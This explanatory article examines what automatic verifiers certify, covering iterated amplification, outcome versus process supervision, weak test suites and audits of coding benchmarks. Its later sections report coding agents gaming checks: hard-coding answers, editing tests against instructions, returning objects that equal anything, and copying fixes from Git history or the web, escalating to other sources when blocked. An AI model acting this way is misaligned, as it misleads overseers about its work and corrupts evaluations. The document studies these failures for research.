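# What unit tests, proof checkers and rubric graders certify about a solution

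## Automatic checks in place of human approval

Much of the training and testing of AI systems now relies on checks that run without human involvement. Most of these checks are of three kinds. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares each result with an expected one. A proof checker tests whether a mathematical argument written in a formal language establishes its conclusion. A rubric grader is a language model that scores an answer against a written list of criteria. All three are verifiers, a term for any automatic procedure that takes a task and a proposed solution and returns accept, reject or a score.

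Some earlier proposals for training had a person decide whether to accept a solution. Unlike a program, a person can accept or refuse for reasons that nobody wrote down beforehand, so it matters exactly what a program's acceptance covers.

### A person with assistants

Any learning system needs a signal of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label images. Neither source works for designing a transit system or managing the security of a large network, because no single person can do either job or judge it properly. Trainers then tend to use a measurable substitute, such as user-reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes hard enough for the substitute may learn to maintain a false appearance of success.

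Iterated amplification keeps a person, H, in charge and gives her copies of a model, X, as assistants. H receives a question too large for her, such as whether a city should build a tram line, and breaks it into smaller ones, such as what the line would cost and how many people would ride it. The copies of X answer these, and H combines their answers into a reply. X then trains on the team's replies until it can produce similar ones alone, H gets copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. At first X answers at random, so H has to work out the answers herself. Later she spends more of her time coordinating the copies. To save her time, a second model learns to predict how she splits questions and combines answers, and it takes her place when the system generates training data.

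X can learn by imitating the assisted person, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes as probably the most straightforward version, or by training with her assisted judgment as the reward. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need a reward. Neither version uses an external score. They named this as the key difference from Expert Iteration, a closely related method in which a search procedure finds better moves by an external standard, such as winning the game, and the model learns to copy them. In amplification, the standard for a good answer comes only from how H picks her subquestions and combines the answers.

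The 2018 experiments tested the learning loop without a person. A hard-coded algorithm took the role of H, the human, on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X, the model being trained, learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The paper acknowledges that the experiments left open whether people can split up messy real questions this way. In *Amplifying AI training*, Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from people.

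H's role matters for what follows because she can object to how a result came about as well as to the result. If she sees that the forecast of tram passengers rests on stolen phone records, she can reject it however accurate it is. Christiano's wider research programme relied on this power. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes training an agent both to act well and to answer questions about why it acted, in as much detail as the operator likes. It compares this to a boss who questions an employee closely about a report. The operator thoroughly evaluates a random sample of the justifications and punishes any that seem subversive.

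H can object only to what she sees and understands, and if she refuses everything she cannot follow, she will refuse some excellent ideas. She also does not see how X works inside once it has trained. Christiano and colleagues expected that the trained X would generally not solve problems by splitting them the way H does.

### Supervising the result or the steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome-based supervision as feedback on the final result and process-based supervision as feedback on each step of the reasoning. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies the distinction to a system that advises on business decisions. Under outcome-based training, the system learns from business returns, so it comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. Under process-based training, it imitates decisions that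 look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help her evaluate them. Process-based training is closely related to amplification, and *Thoughts on process-based supervision* reports that the writer Holden Karnofsky credited the idea mainly to Christiano.

Uesato and colleagues measured how much the choice matters on grade-school math word problems. Apart from five worked examples in its prompt, one version of their model learned only from whether its final number was right. Another learned from full solutions written by people. They got the final answer wrong about equally often, in 23.5% and 22.3% of problems. Among solutions that reached the right number, annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The annotation was noisy. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to object or as high as 31.7% if one was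 enough, and the two models' ranges overlap. Still, a check on the final number would miss all of these faulty steps, because the solutions containing them ended in the right number.

Process supervision may also improve final answers on harder problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that it leads to significantly better performance on the MATH dataset, even when only the final answers count.

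### A program where the person stood

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method that spread through the industry, supervises outcomes. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than amplification. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and that model scores the language model's outputs during training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, kept RLHF's training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function.

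The loop of proposing, checking and reinforcing survived the swap. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the verifier passes or fails each one, and an update makes solutions like the passing ones more likely. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to maximise:

$$\text{average of } r(x, y) \; - \; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the task, y is a solution that the current model π_θ produces, and r(x, y) is the verifier's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The remaining term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from what it retains from the reference version, the model can learn what the trainers want from a solution only through r. If a good solution and a bad one both score 1, this objective does not reward the good one more.

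*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, describes a simple verifier of this kind. For math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler and a suite of prepared test cases checked the solutions. A second reward, with equal weight, covered formatting. According to *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), this work demonstrated that training on outcomes can bring out strong reasoning without any supervision of the steps.

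By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in building language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also attributed most of that year's progress in capability to it.

One good reason to replace human approval with automatic checks is that people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A model of their preferences costs less to use but is easy to fool. DeepSeek's team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which the learner finds outputs that score well without being good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check by how much a pass proves and how hard it is to pass without deserving to. Proof assistants come first and executable tests second. Human experts are sixth, because the system under test can mislead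 them, and a language model's own judgment is last. By that ranking, replacing a person with a test suite makes the check stronger, but replacing a person with a rubric grader makes it weaker. However, the ranking doesn't measure how much of the task a check covers, and an expert who can ask any question can cover more than a list of expected outputs.

Training also still uses human judgment. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1's training added preference models for helpfulness and safety in a stage that followed the one with rule-based rewards. Researchers still pursue the older line of thought for work that no program can check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) counts scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes amplification, among the leading candidates for training agents on tasks that are hard to supervise.

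### Four layers under a verdict

A verdict depends on four layers, and a fault in any of them can make the verdict misleading. The word problems that Uesato and colleagues used are simple enough to show all four.

The top level is the intended task, which is what the person who set it wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. Sometimes the intent itself is unsettled. Annotators in that study flagged some of the problems as ambiguous, and when a question has two fair readings, a single expected answer fits only one of them.

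The verifier checks solutions against a specification, which is a written substitute for the intended task. The specification may be a set of test cases, a formal statement or a rubric. For the word problems, it is an answer key with one number per question. If the setter wanted solutions that a pupil could learn from, the key omits nearly everything she cared about.

The verifier that applies the specification is software, with bugs and shortcuts. Exact text matching is one such shortcut. It works well enough on this dataset because all the answers are whole numbers, but it would reject a final answer of "0.5" if the answer key had "1/2".

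The verdict also depends on the machine that runs the verifier. A computer short of memory can kill a correct program before it finishes and record a failure. A solution that is itself a program running alongside its checker may be able to access the files or processes that determine the verdict.

Repairing one layer does not improve the others. Even if a proof checker's code and the machine it runs on are flawless, it cannot, as Ding and colleagues point out, determine whether the formal statement captures the informal claim behind it.

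A false accept occurs when the verifier passes a solution that does not do the intended task, and a false reject occurs when it fails a solution that does. Because these definitions refer to the intended task rather than the specification, a verifier that follows its specification exactly can still make either error. Whether a verdict is an error also depends on what someone wanted from the solution. If a solution reaches the right number through faulty working, passing it is a correct accept for a person who needed only the number, but a false accept for a teacher who needed the working.

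Programmers and logicians use the words "sound" and "complete" differently. Programmers call a set of tests "incomplete" when it covers few of the inputs that the code might meet. Such tests mostly cause false accepts, because wrong code can pass if it fails only on untried inputs. A logician would call this unsoundness. A proof checker is sound if it accepts a proof only when the statement follows from the stated axioms. In logic, a system of axioms and rules is complete if every truth it can express has a proof in it. When the system is incomplete, the checker can never accept some truths, because they have no proof in the system. It is safer to say that tests cover few inputs, and to keep "sound" and "complete" for logic.

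### Unwanted means, and a small task

An unwanted means is a way of obtaining a pass that the person who set the task would have forbidden if asked. A solution can use one and still do the intended task. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to get a table for Friday at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant phones the restaurant, pretends to be another guest, cancels that guest's reservation and takes the table. The manager would have forbidden this, but a check for a booking in the manager's name will pass. Because the booking is genuine, the pass is not a false accept. Other unwanted means leave the task undone, as when a pupil copies the answer key, and then the pass is a false accept as well.

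In Christiano's scheme, H could have refused the table once she learned about the phone call. A verifier that checks only the booking can't reject it because of the call unless someone anticipated such calls and added a check for them. Developers can restore part of what H could do by also reviewing the actions a model takes to reach a result.

One small programming task is enough to compare what the different verifiers catch and miss. The task is to write a function that takes any list of numbers and returns a list of the same numbers, each occurring as often as before, in order from smallest to largest. Sorting suits automatic checking far better than the tram line does, because few tasks are easier to state and almost nobody disagrees about what counts as doing it.

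## What a passed set of unit tests shows

A unit test of the sorting function begins with an input that the tester chose, such as the list [3, 1, 2]. The test program runs the function on that list and compares what comes back with the expected output, [1, 2, 3], which the tester supplied in advance. If the two match, the test passes. If they differ, or if the function crashes or exceeds a time limit, the test fails. Testers usually write several such tests and accept a solution only if it passes all of them. A small suite might look like this:

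| Input | Expected output | Why the tester chose it |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | An ordinary list that is out of order |
| [7, 10] | [7, 10] | A function that sorts numbers as text would put 10 before 7 |
| [ ] | [ ] | Careless code often crashes on an empty list |

Passing all three tests shows only that the function returned the expected outputs on these inputs, in this environment, on this run. A function that uses random numbers can pass on one run and fail on the next, and a different version of the programming language can change the result. The expected outputs may also be wrong. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined HumanEval, a popular set of 164 programming tasks, and found defects in 18 of its reference solutions. One that was supposed to check whether a date was valid rejected 31 December 1999.

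### What the three tests leave open

Many wrong functions pass the suite above. One that throws away repeated numbers passes because none of the three lists contains a repeat. One that ignores minus signs passes because none contains a negative number. Another goes through the list once, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. One time through is enough to sort [3, 1, 2], but it turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3].

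ChatGPT made a mistake of this kind on a HumanEval task that asks for a sorted list of the elements two lists share. Its solution sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not keep its elements in order. On HumanEval's own test inputs, the elements happened to come out in order, so the solution passed. Liu and colleagues exposed the mistake with an extra test that used the list [6, 8, 1].

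A function can also return the right output for every list and still be useless or harmful in ways that tests comparing only outputs would miss. It might try every ordering until it finds the sorted one. Three numbers have six orderings, but twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, so in practice the function would never finish. It might fill the computer's memory, scramble the caller's original list while returning a correct new one, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. The code might also be too tangled for anyone to maintain. A tester who anticipates these problems can add checks for some of them, such as a time limit or a comparison of the original list before and after the call, but readability is much harder to test.

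### From passes to a failure rate

Passing tests can support a claim about untested inputs if the tester draws the test inputs at random. Suppose the function fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

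The approximation holds for all but small n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 300 random tests all pass, the bound is about 1%. With three tests, the exact formula gives 63%, which is almost no assurance.

The bound means that a function failing on more than 1% of inputs would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. It does not mean that this function has a 95% chance of failing on at most 1% of inputs, because that chance also depends on how common bad functions are among the ones being tested.

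Detecting rare faults takes very large samples. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, mainly from Stanford, gives the example of a program that fails on one input in 10,000. It has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Bringing the upper bound on a program's failure rate down to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

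The calculation also rests on two assumptions, and in the testing of AI-written code both often fail.

One assumption is that test inputs are drawn with the same probabilities as inputs in real use. Engineers can approximate this for a reactor's shutdown system, because a simulator can generate realistic demands. Hand-picked inputs like the three in the table don't meet the assumption, so the formula gives no bound for them. They may still be more useful than random ones, since a tester who suspects a particular fault can test for it directly. Random inputs from the wrong source can do harm if they make people trust the code. A list of ten random decimals almost never contains a repeat, so a function that wrongly drops repeats would pass 300 such tests but fail on lists of exam marks, where repeats are common.

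Test inputs often differ from real ones in size. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a fault in Java's built-in binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list. The code calculated the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum. In a very long list, the sum could exceed the largest number the variable could hold. The fault remained for nearly a decade because no test used a long enough list.

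Java's sorting routine, TimSort, had a fault that was even harder to hit by chance. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to prove the routine correct and found that it could crash, as they report in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*. According to de Gouw and de Boer, billions of phones, computers and cloud services used TimSort by then. The algorithm divides a list into stretches that are already in order and records their lengths in a table of limited size. The programmers had relied on a rule about how those lengths relate to one another, but certain long lists broke the rule and made the table overflow. The maintainers had already enlarged the table once and marked the fault as fixed, but a test case in the OpenJDK bug report *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays* showed that the larger table was still too small. Random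 tests would almost certainly have missed this. The tiny failure rate estimated from them would have been right for everyday lists, but it would not have protected against someone who chose a list to cause a crash.

The other assumption is that nobody fitted the program to the tests. If its author saw the tests, the program may do well on those inputs and badly on others. In the extreme case, it checks for the test inputs and returns stored answers. The assumption also fails if someone generates many programs and keeps one because it passed.

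Repeating a test doesn't help either, because the runs are not independent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that, in training, a weak suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time, so the error does not average out. The paper cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks for training, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

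### Better tests and more tests

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that run during the tests. High coverage is a weak guarantee of correctness. The three tests above give full coverage of the sorting function that walks along the list only once, because they run every line and include both neighbours that need swapping and neighbours that don't. The function is still wrong because it lacks the code to repeat the walk, and coverage doesn't detect missing code.

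Mutation testing is a stricter way to judge a suite. The tester plants small faults in a correct program, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and counts how many of the faulty versions the suite rejects.

Liu and colleagues could compare these approaches because they had a great many tests to choose from. Their system, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to propose difficult inputs for each HumanEval task and then altered those inputs automatically to produce more. The average number of tests per task went from 9.6 to 764, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. They then looked for small subsets of the tests that would do the same job:

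| Tests used for each task | Average number | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Subset that preserves coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Subset that catches the same planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Subset that catches the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full EvalPlus suite | 764 | 76.2% |

About 14 tests, picked because they had caught real mistakes, detected most of the wrong programs that the full suite of 764 tests detected. The subset that preserved coverage missed most of those programs.

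Larger programs show the same pattern. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code and has to write a patch, or set of code changes. The patch must pass the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests that check whether everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened in 2024.

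*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened a benchmark's tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and the leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail if the password were a number.

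Yu and colleagues first had a language model write extra tests, which exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not yet run raised this only to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, along with new tests to reject them, which brought the total to 251. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

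### Whether more tests could ever be enough

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that no number of extra tests can guarantee that a passing solution is correct, mainly because a test suite is finite. Whatever lists a tester chooses, someone could write a function that sorts those lists correctly and returns nonsense for another. They add an argument from computability. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish, so a tester who is still waiting for a function to return can't always know whether it is slow or stuck. Because a proof can cover every input at once, Amrollahi and colleagues want benchmarks to require proofs as well as tests.

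The argument from finiteness is correct for a tester who knows nothing about how the program works, but a tester who knows its structure can sometimes show that it is correct with a finite suite. Suppose a function is meant to sort lists of ten numbers using only a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. By a theorem called the zero-one principle, if such a function sorts all 1,024 ten-item lists of zeros and ones, it sorts every list of ten numbers. Those 1,024 tests are enough only because a mathematical proof connects the tested inputs to the rest.

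More importantly, the argument leaves open how many wrong programs pass a good suite. EvalPlus and SWE-ABS caught many that weaker suites had accepted, and Amrollahi and colleagues concede that stronger tests close many practical gaps. Their experiment doesn't measure the gaps that remain. They had two models write functions for 342 small tasks in Lean, a language that can express both programs and proofs. When a function passed its tests, the same model tried to prove it correct and, if that failed, to prove it wrong. Neither model proved any test-passing function wrong. Most of these functions had no proof either way, including 113 of the 142 test-passing functions that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for one of the two task sets. The researchers accept that most of the undecided functions are probably correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how poorly models prove things about their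 code than of how often tests mislead.

Amrollahi and colleagues' case studies of real bugs are more persuasive. SymPy, a mathematics library, had a function for listing the rearrangements of a list in which no item keeps its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. The bug had no effect on lists already sorted, and the code passed the project's tests. They wrote a one-line formal description of the requirement, which the buggy version violates and the repaired version satisfies.

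One more test, on the list [1, 0], would also have caught this bug. But a tester has to think of trying an unsorted list, while whoever writes the formal description needs to know only what the function should do. For a simple function, a thoughtful tester may well think of it. Larger programs have more situations to foresee, which strengthens the case for proofs, although the proofs also become harder to write.

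### Correct programs that fail

A test suite can also reject a correct solution. Suppose the sorting tests call a function named `sort_ascending`, but that name isn't in the task description. A correct solution that uses a different name would fail every test.

Strengthening a suite can introduce such errors. When Yu and colleagues checked their new tests, they found that in 53 of the 500 tasks the tests required details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests before reporting their main results. Excluding the 53 tasks instead lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or about 15% of the total, which is a more cautious estimate of how many accepted patches were wrong.

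False rejects were the main finding when OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138:

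- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations, and its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task did not describe. The developers of one fix had dealt with three issues at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
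- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not check the problems it left out. This selection also explains why OpenAI found mostly false rejects, while Yu and colleagues, who examined patches that had passed, found false accepts.

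OpenAI also found that the models it examined had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added a parameter of that name. Passing such a test is poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem of the same kind.

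At the time, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger changes and more programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken this way, or 27.4% of the 731. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

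The faults included tests that were too strict, instructions that were incomplete or misleading, and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little. This was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

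OpenAI conducted both audits and has an interest in the outcome, since faulty tests excuse some of its models' failures. It does publish examples that readers can check. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### What maintainers make of passing patches

Maintainers check more than the tests do when they decide whether to accept a patch into a project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues. The maintainers were not told who or what had written each patch. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests but could not run the tests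 themselves.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the models' results accordingly. Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks on which a model satisfied the maintainers was on average 24 percentage points below the share on which it passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed.

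Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so passing them was a false accept by almost any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Passing these was a false accept only if the intended task included writing code the project could keep and maintain.

METR also looked for false rejects among 31 patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues involved. Differences in selection may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI deliberately concentrated on problems that its model kept failing. METR's sample was also small. Even if it had been random, one such issue in 27 would leave a 95% upper bound of about 16% on the share of such issues.

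METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had one attempt each and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers' objections did give model developers usable feedback, because a reviewer can explain that a patch duplicates existing code or is too hard to follow. The tests had passed those same patches.

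## How code passes its tests without doing the task

The wrong solutions so far were mistakes, such as a missing step or a case that nobody tried. Code can also pass because its author, human or model, aimed at the tests instead of the task. This happens in three main ways, each involving a different layer that the verdict depends on. Special-casing exploits the specification with code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. Tampering attacks the verifier by changing or disabling the tests or the program that scores them. Answer retrieval uses the environment the author works in, where the author copies an existing solution from the project's records or the web.

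### A sorting function that does not sort

A function can pass the three sorting tests by special-casing them with a lookup table of inputs and answers. If the list it receives is in the table, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns the list unchanged. The table needs only one entry, for [3, 1, 2], because the other two test inputs, [7, 10] and the empty list, are already in order. The function passes all three tests but returns [2, 1] unsorted.

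Other code that passes its tests without doing the task is harder to tell from honest work. A function might sort lists of up to three numbers and return longer lists unchanged. Its author may have meant to cheat, or may have tried and failed to find a general method. Storing answers isn't always a fault, since programmers often precompute common results to make a program faster.

Code can pass in an even simpler way when the check never compares its output with an expected answer. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes how GenProg, a system that evolves programs by trial and selection, had to sort a list and returned an empty one. The empty list passed because the check looked only at whether the output was in order. The three tests above would reject a function that returns an empty list, since two of them expect numbers back.

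### What agents do when the tests are within reach

Gabor and colleagues also measured how often coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, cheat when cheating is easy. Each agent had ten minutes to solve a hard programming-contest problem in a folder that held the problem, most of its tests with their expected outputs, and the script that ran them. The agent could edit all of these files. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests, without telling the agent.

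On the 145 problems whose tests matched the problem statement, cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. Google's Gemini CLI never hard-coded answers, but it edited the test script once. Sonnet 4 more often wrote what the researchers call heuristic solutions, which it did on 20.7% of the problems. One tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, guessing that the answer to most large test cases was 0.

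The other nine problems had faulty tests that reject correct code. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a correct answer, but for one input the tests accepted only 20250126 and 1, so an agent could hardly pass honestly. On these nine problems, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that faulty tests lead agents to cheat, in addition to rejecting correct code.

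In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately made the tests for ordinary coding tasks contradict the instructions. They either changed one expected value or added a second test that required a different result for the same input. For the sorting function, the second method would mean requiring [3, 1, 2] to come back as both [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1]. They instructed agents to follow the written description, never to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

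GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, they mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. Besides editing tests and special-casing, they wrote code that counted its own calls, so the same input could give a different answer the second time. They also returned objects that count as equal to anything, so the test's equality check passed.

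These rates measure how willing a model is to break its instructions when it has no honest way to pass, not the share of ordinary passes that are false. Gabor and colleagues point out that a developer would arguably want the model to correct a wrong test if nobody had forbidden it. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the contest problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. Letting the agent hand the task back to a person then cut the SWE-bench rate to 9%, but the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

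### Long tasks and the gap between visible and hidden tests

Larger programs have more ways to pass their tests without working properly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 systems, ranging from a 1,500-line program that reads a data format to the 110,000-line core of an operating system. The agents could run visible tests, each covering one feature. Held-out tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a held-out test could put all three into a single query. *SpecBench* measured the difference between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

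Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests tended to grow with program length. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

The most blatant case was a lookup table like the one for sorting. Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It used an existing compiler to find the right output for each visible test program and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table over this version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

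Most of what Zhao and colleagues found when they inspected the programs looks like poor engineering, though they call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built earlier, under human supervision and for a different test suite. Although nobody had tuned it to their visible tests, it passed 97.8% of them and only 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The gap is better understood as how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause.

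### Looking up the answer

Many coding benchmarks reuse bugs that developers have already fixed. Git, the tool most projects use to record changes, keeps every past version, so a carelessly made copy of a project can include the fixed version. The fix is often also on GitHub, where many open-source projects publish their code. In a case from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent looked for the original fix before editing anything. It searched the history once for the bug report's number and opened the change that came up.

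A copied fix usually works, so it counts as a false accept only if the task was meant to show whether a model can fix bugs itself. Testing the code cannot distinguish a copied fix from an original one.

In June 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, published an audit of how often a coding agent retrieves an existing fix instead of working one out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the audit, in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks without seeing which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix. Across all attempts, it found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's Git history in 9%.

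Cursor then ran the benchmark again, but removed the history until scoring and blocked network access except to a list of package registries, the sites where programmers download software libraries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Passes with a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all tasks for Opus 4.8, but its score fell by only 14 points under the stricter set-up, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix. This estimate is rough. The stricter set-up may have blocked honest uses of the web, which would make the drop too large. It also left the registries open, and they can hold later versions of the same project, which would make the drop too small. Jain adds that the results depend on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more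 when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor has an interest in the results because it has its own private benchmark to promote, but it reported a larger drop for its own model than for any other in the study.

When an agent is blocked from one source of solutions, it tends to look for another. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes this happening at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. A model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, because the agent had learned to find fixes in the Git history. After the team removed that history, they found agents searching GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, not always successfully. Blocking GitHub was also awkward because the benchmark needed it to install software. Telling agents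 not to copy solutions reduced the cheating but did not end it.

Cutting off internet access is not enough, because the public copies of SWE-Bench Pro tasks can retain later changes, as *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes. Explicit instructions about Git raised the scores of all four Qwen models in that study. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hides the Git history until scoring and blocks GitHub, but still warns that stronger models may find other workarounds.

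Jain prefers benchmarks built from private code because agents can then keep their normal tools. But a private project's history can also contain the answers. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes a benchmark that a company built from its own past changes. Agents found the answers in the Git history and in the company's GitHub records of those changes.

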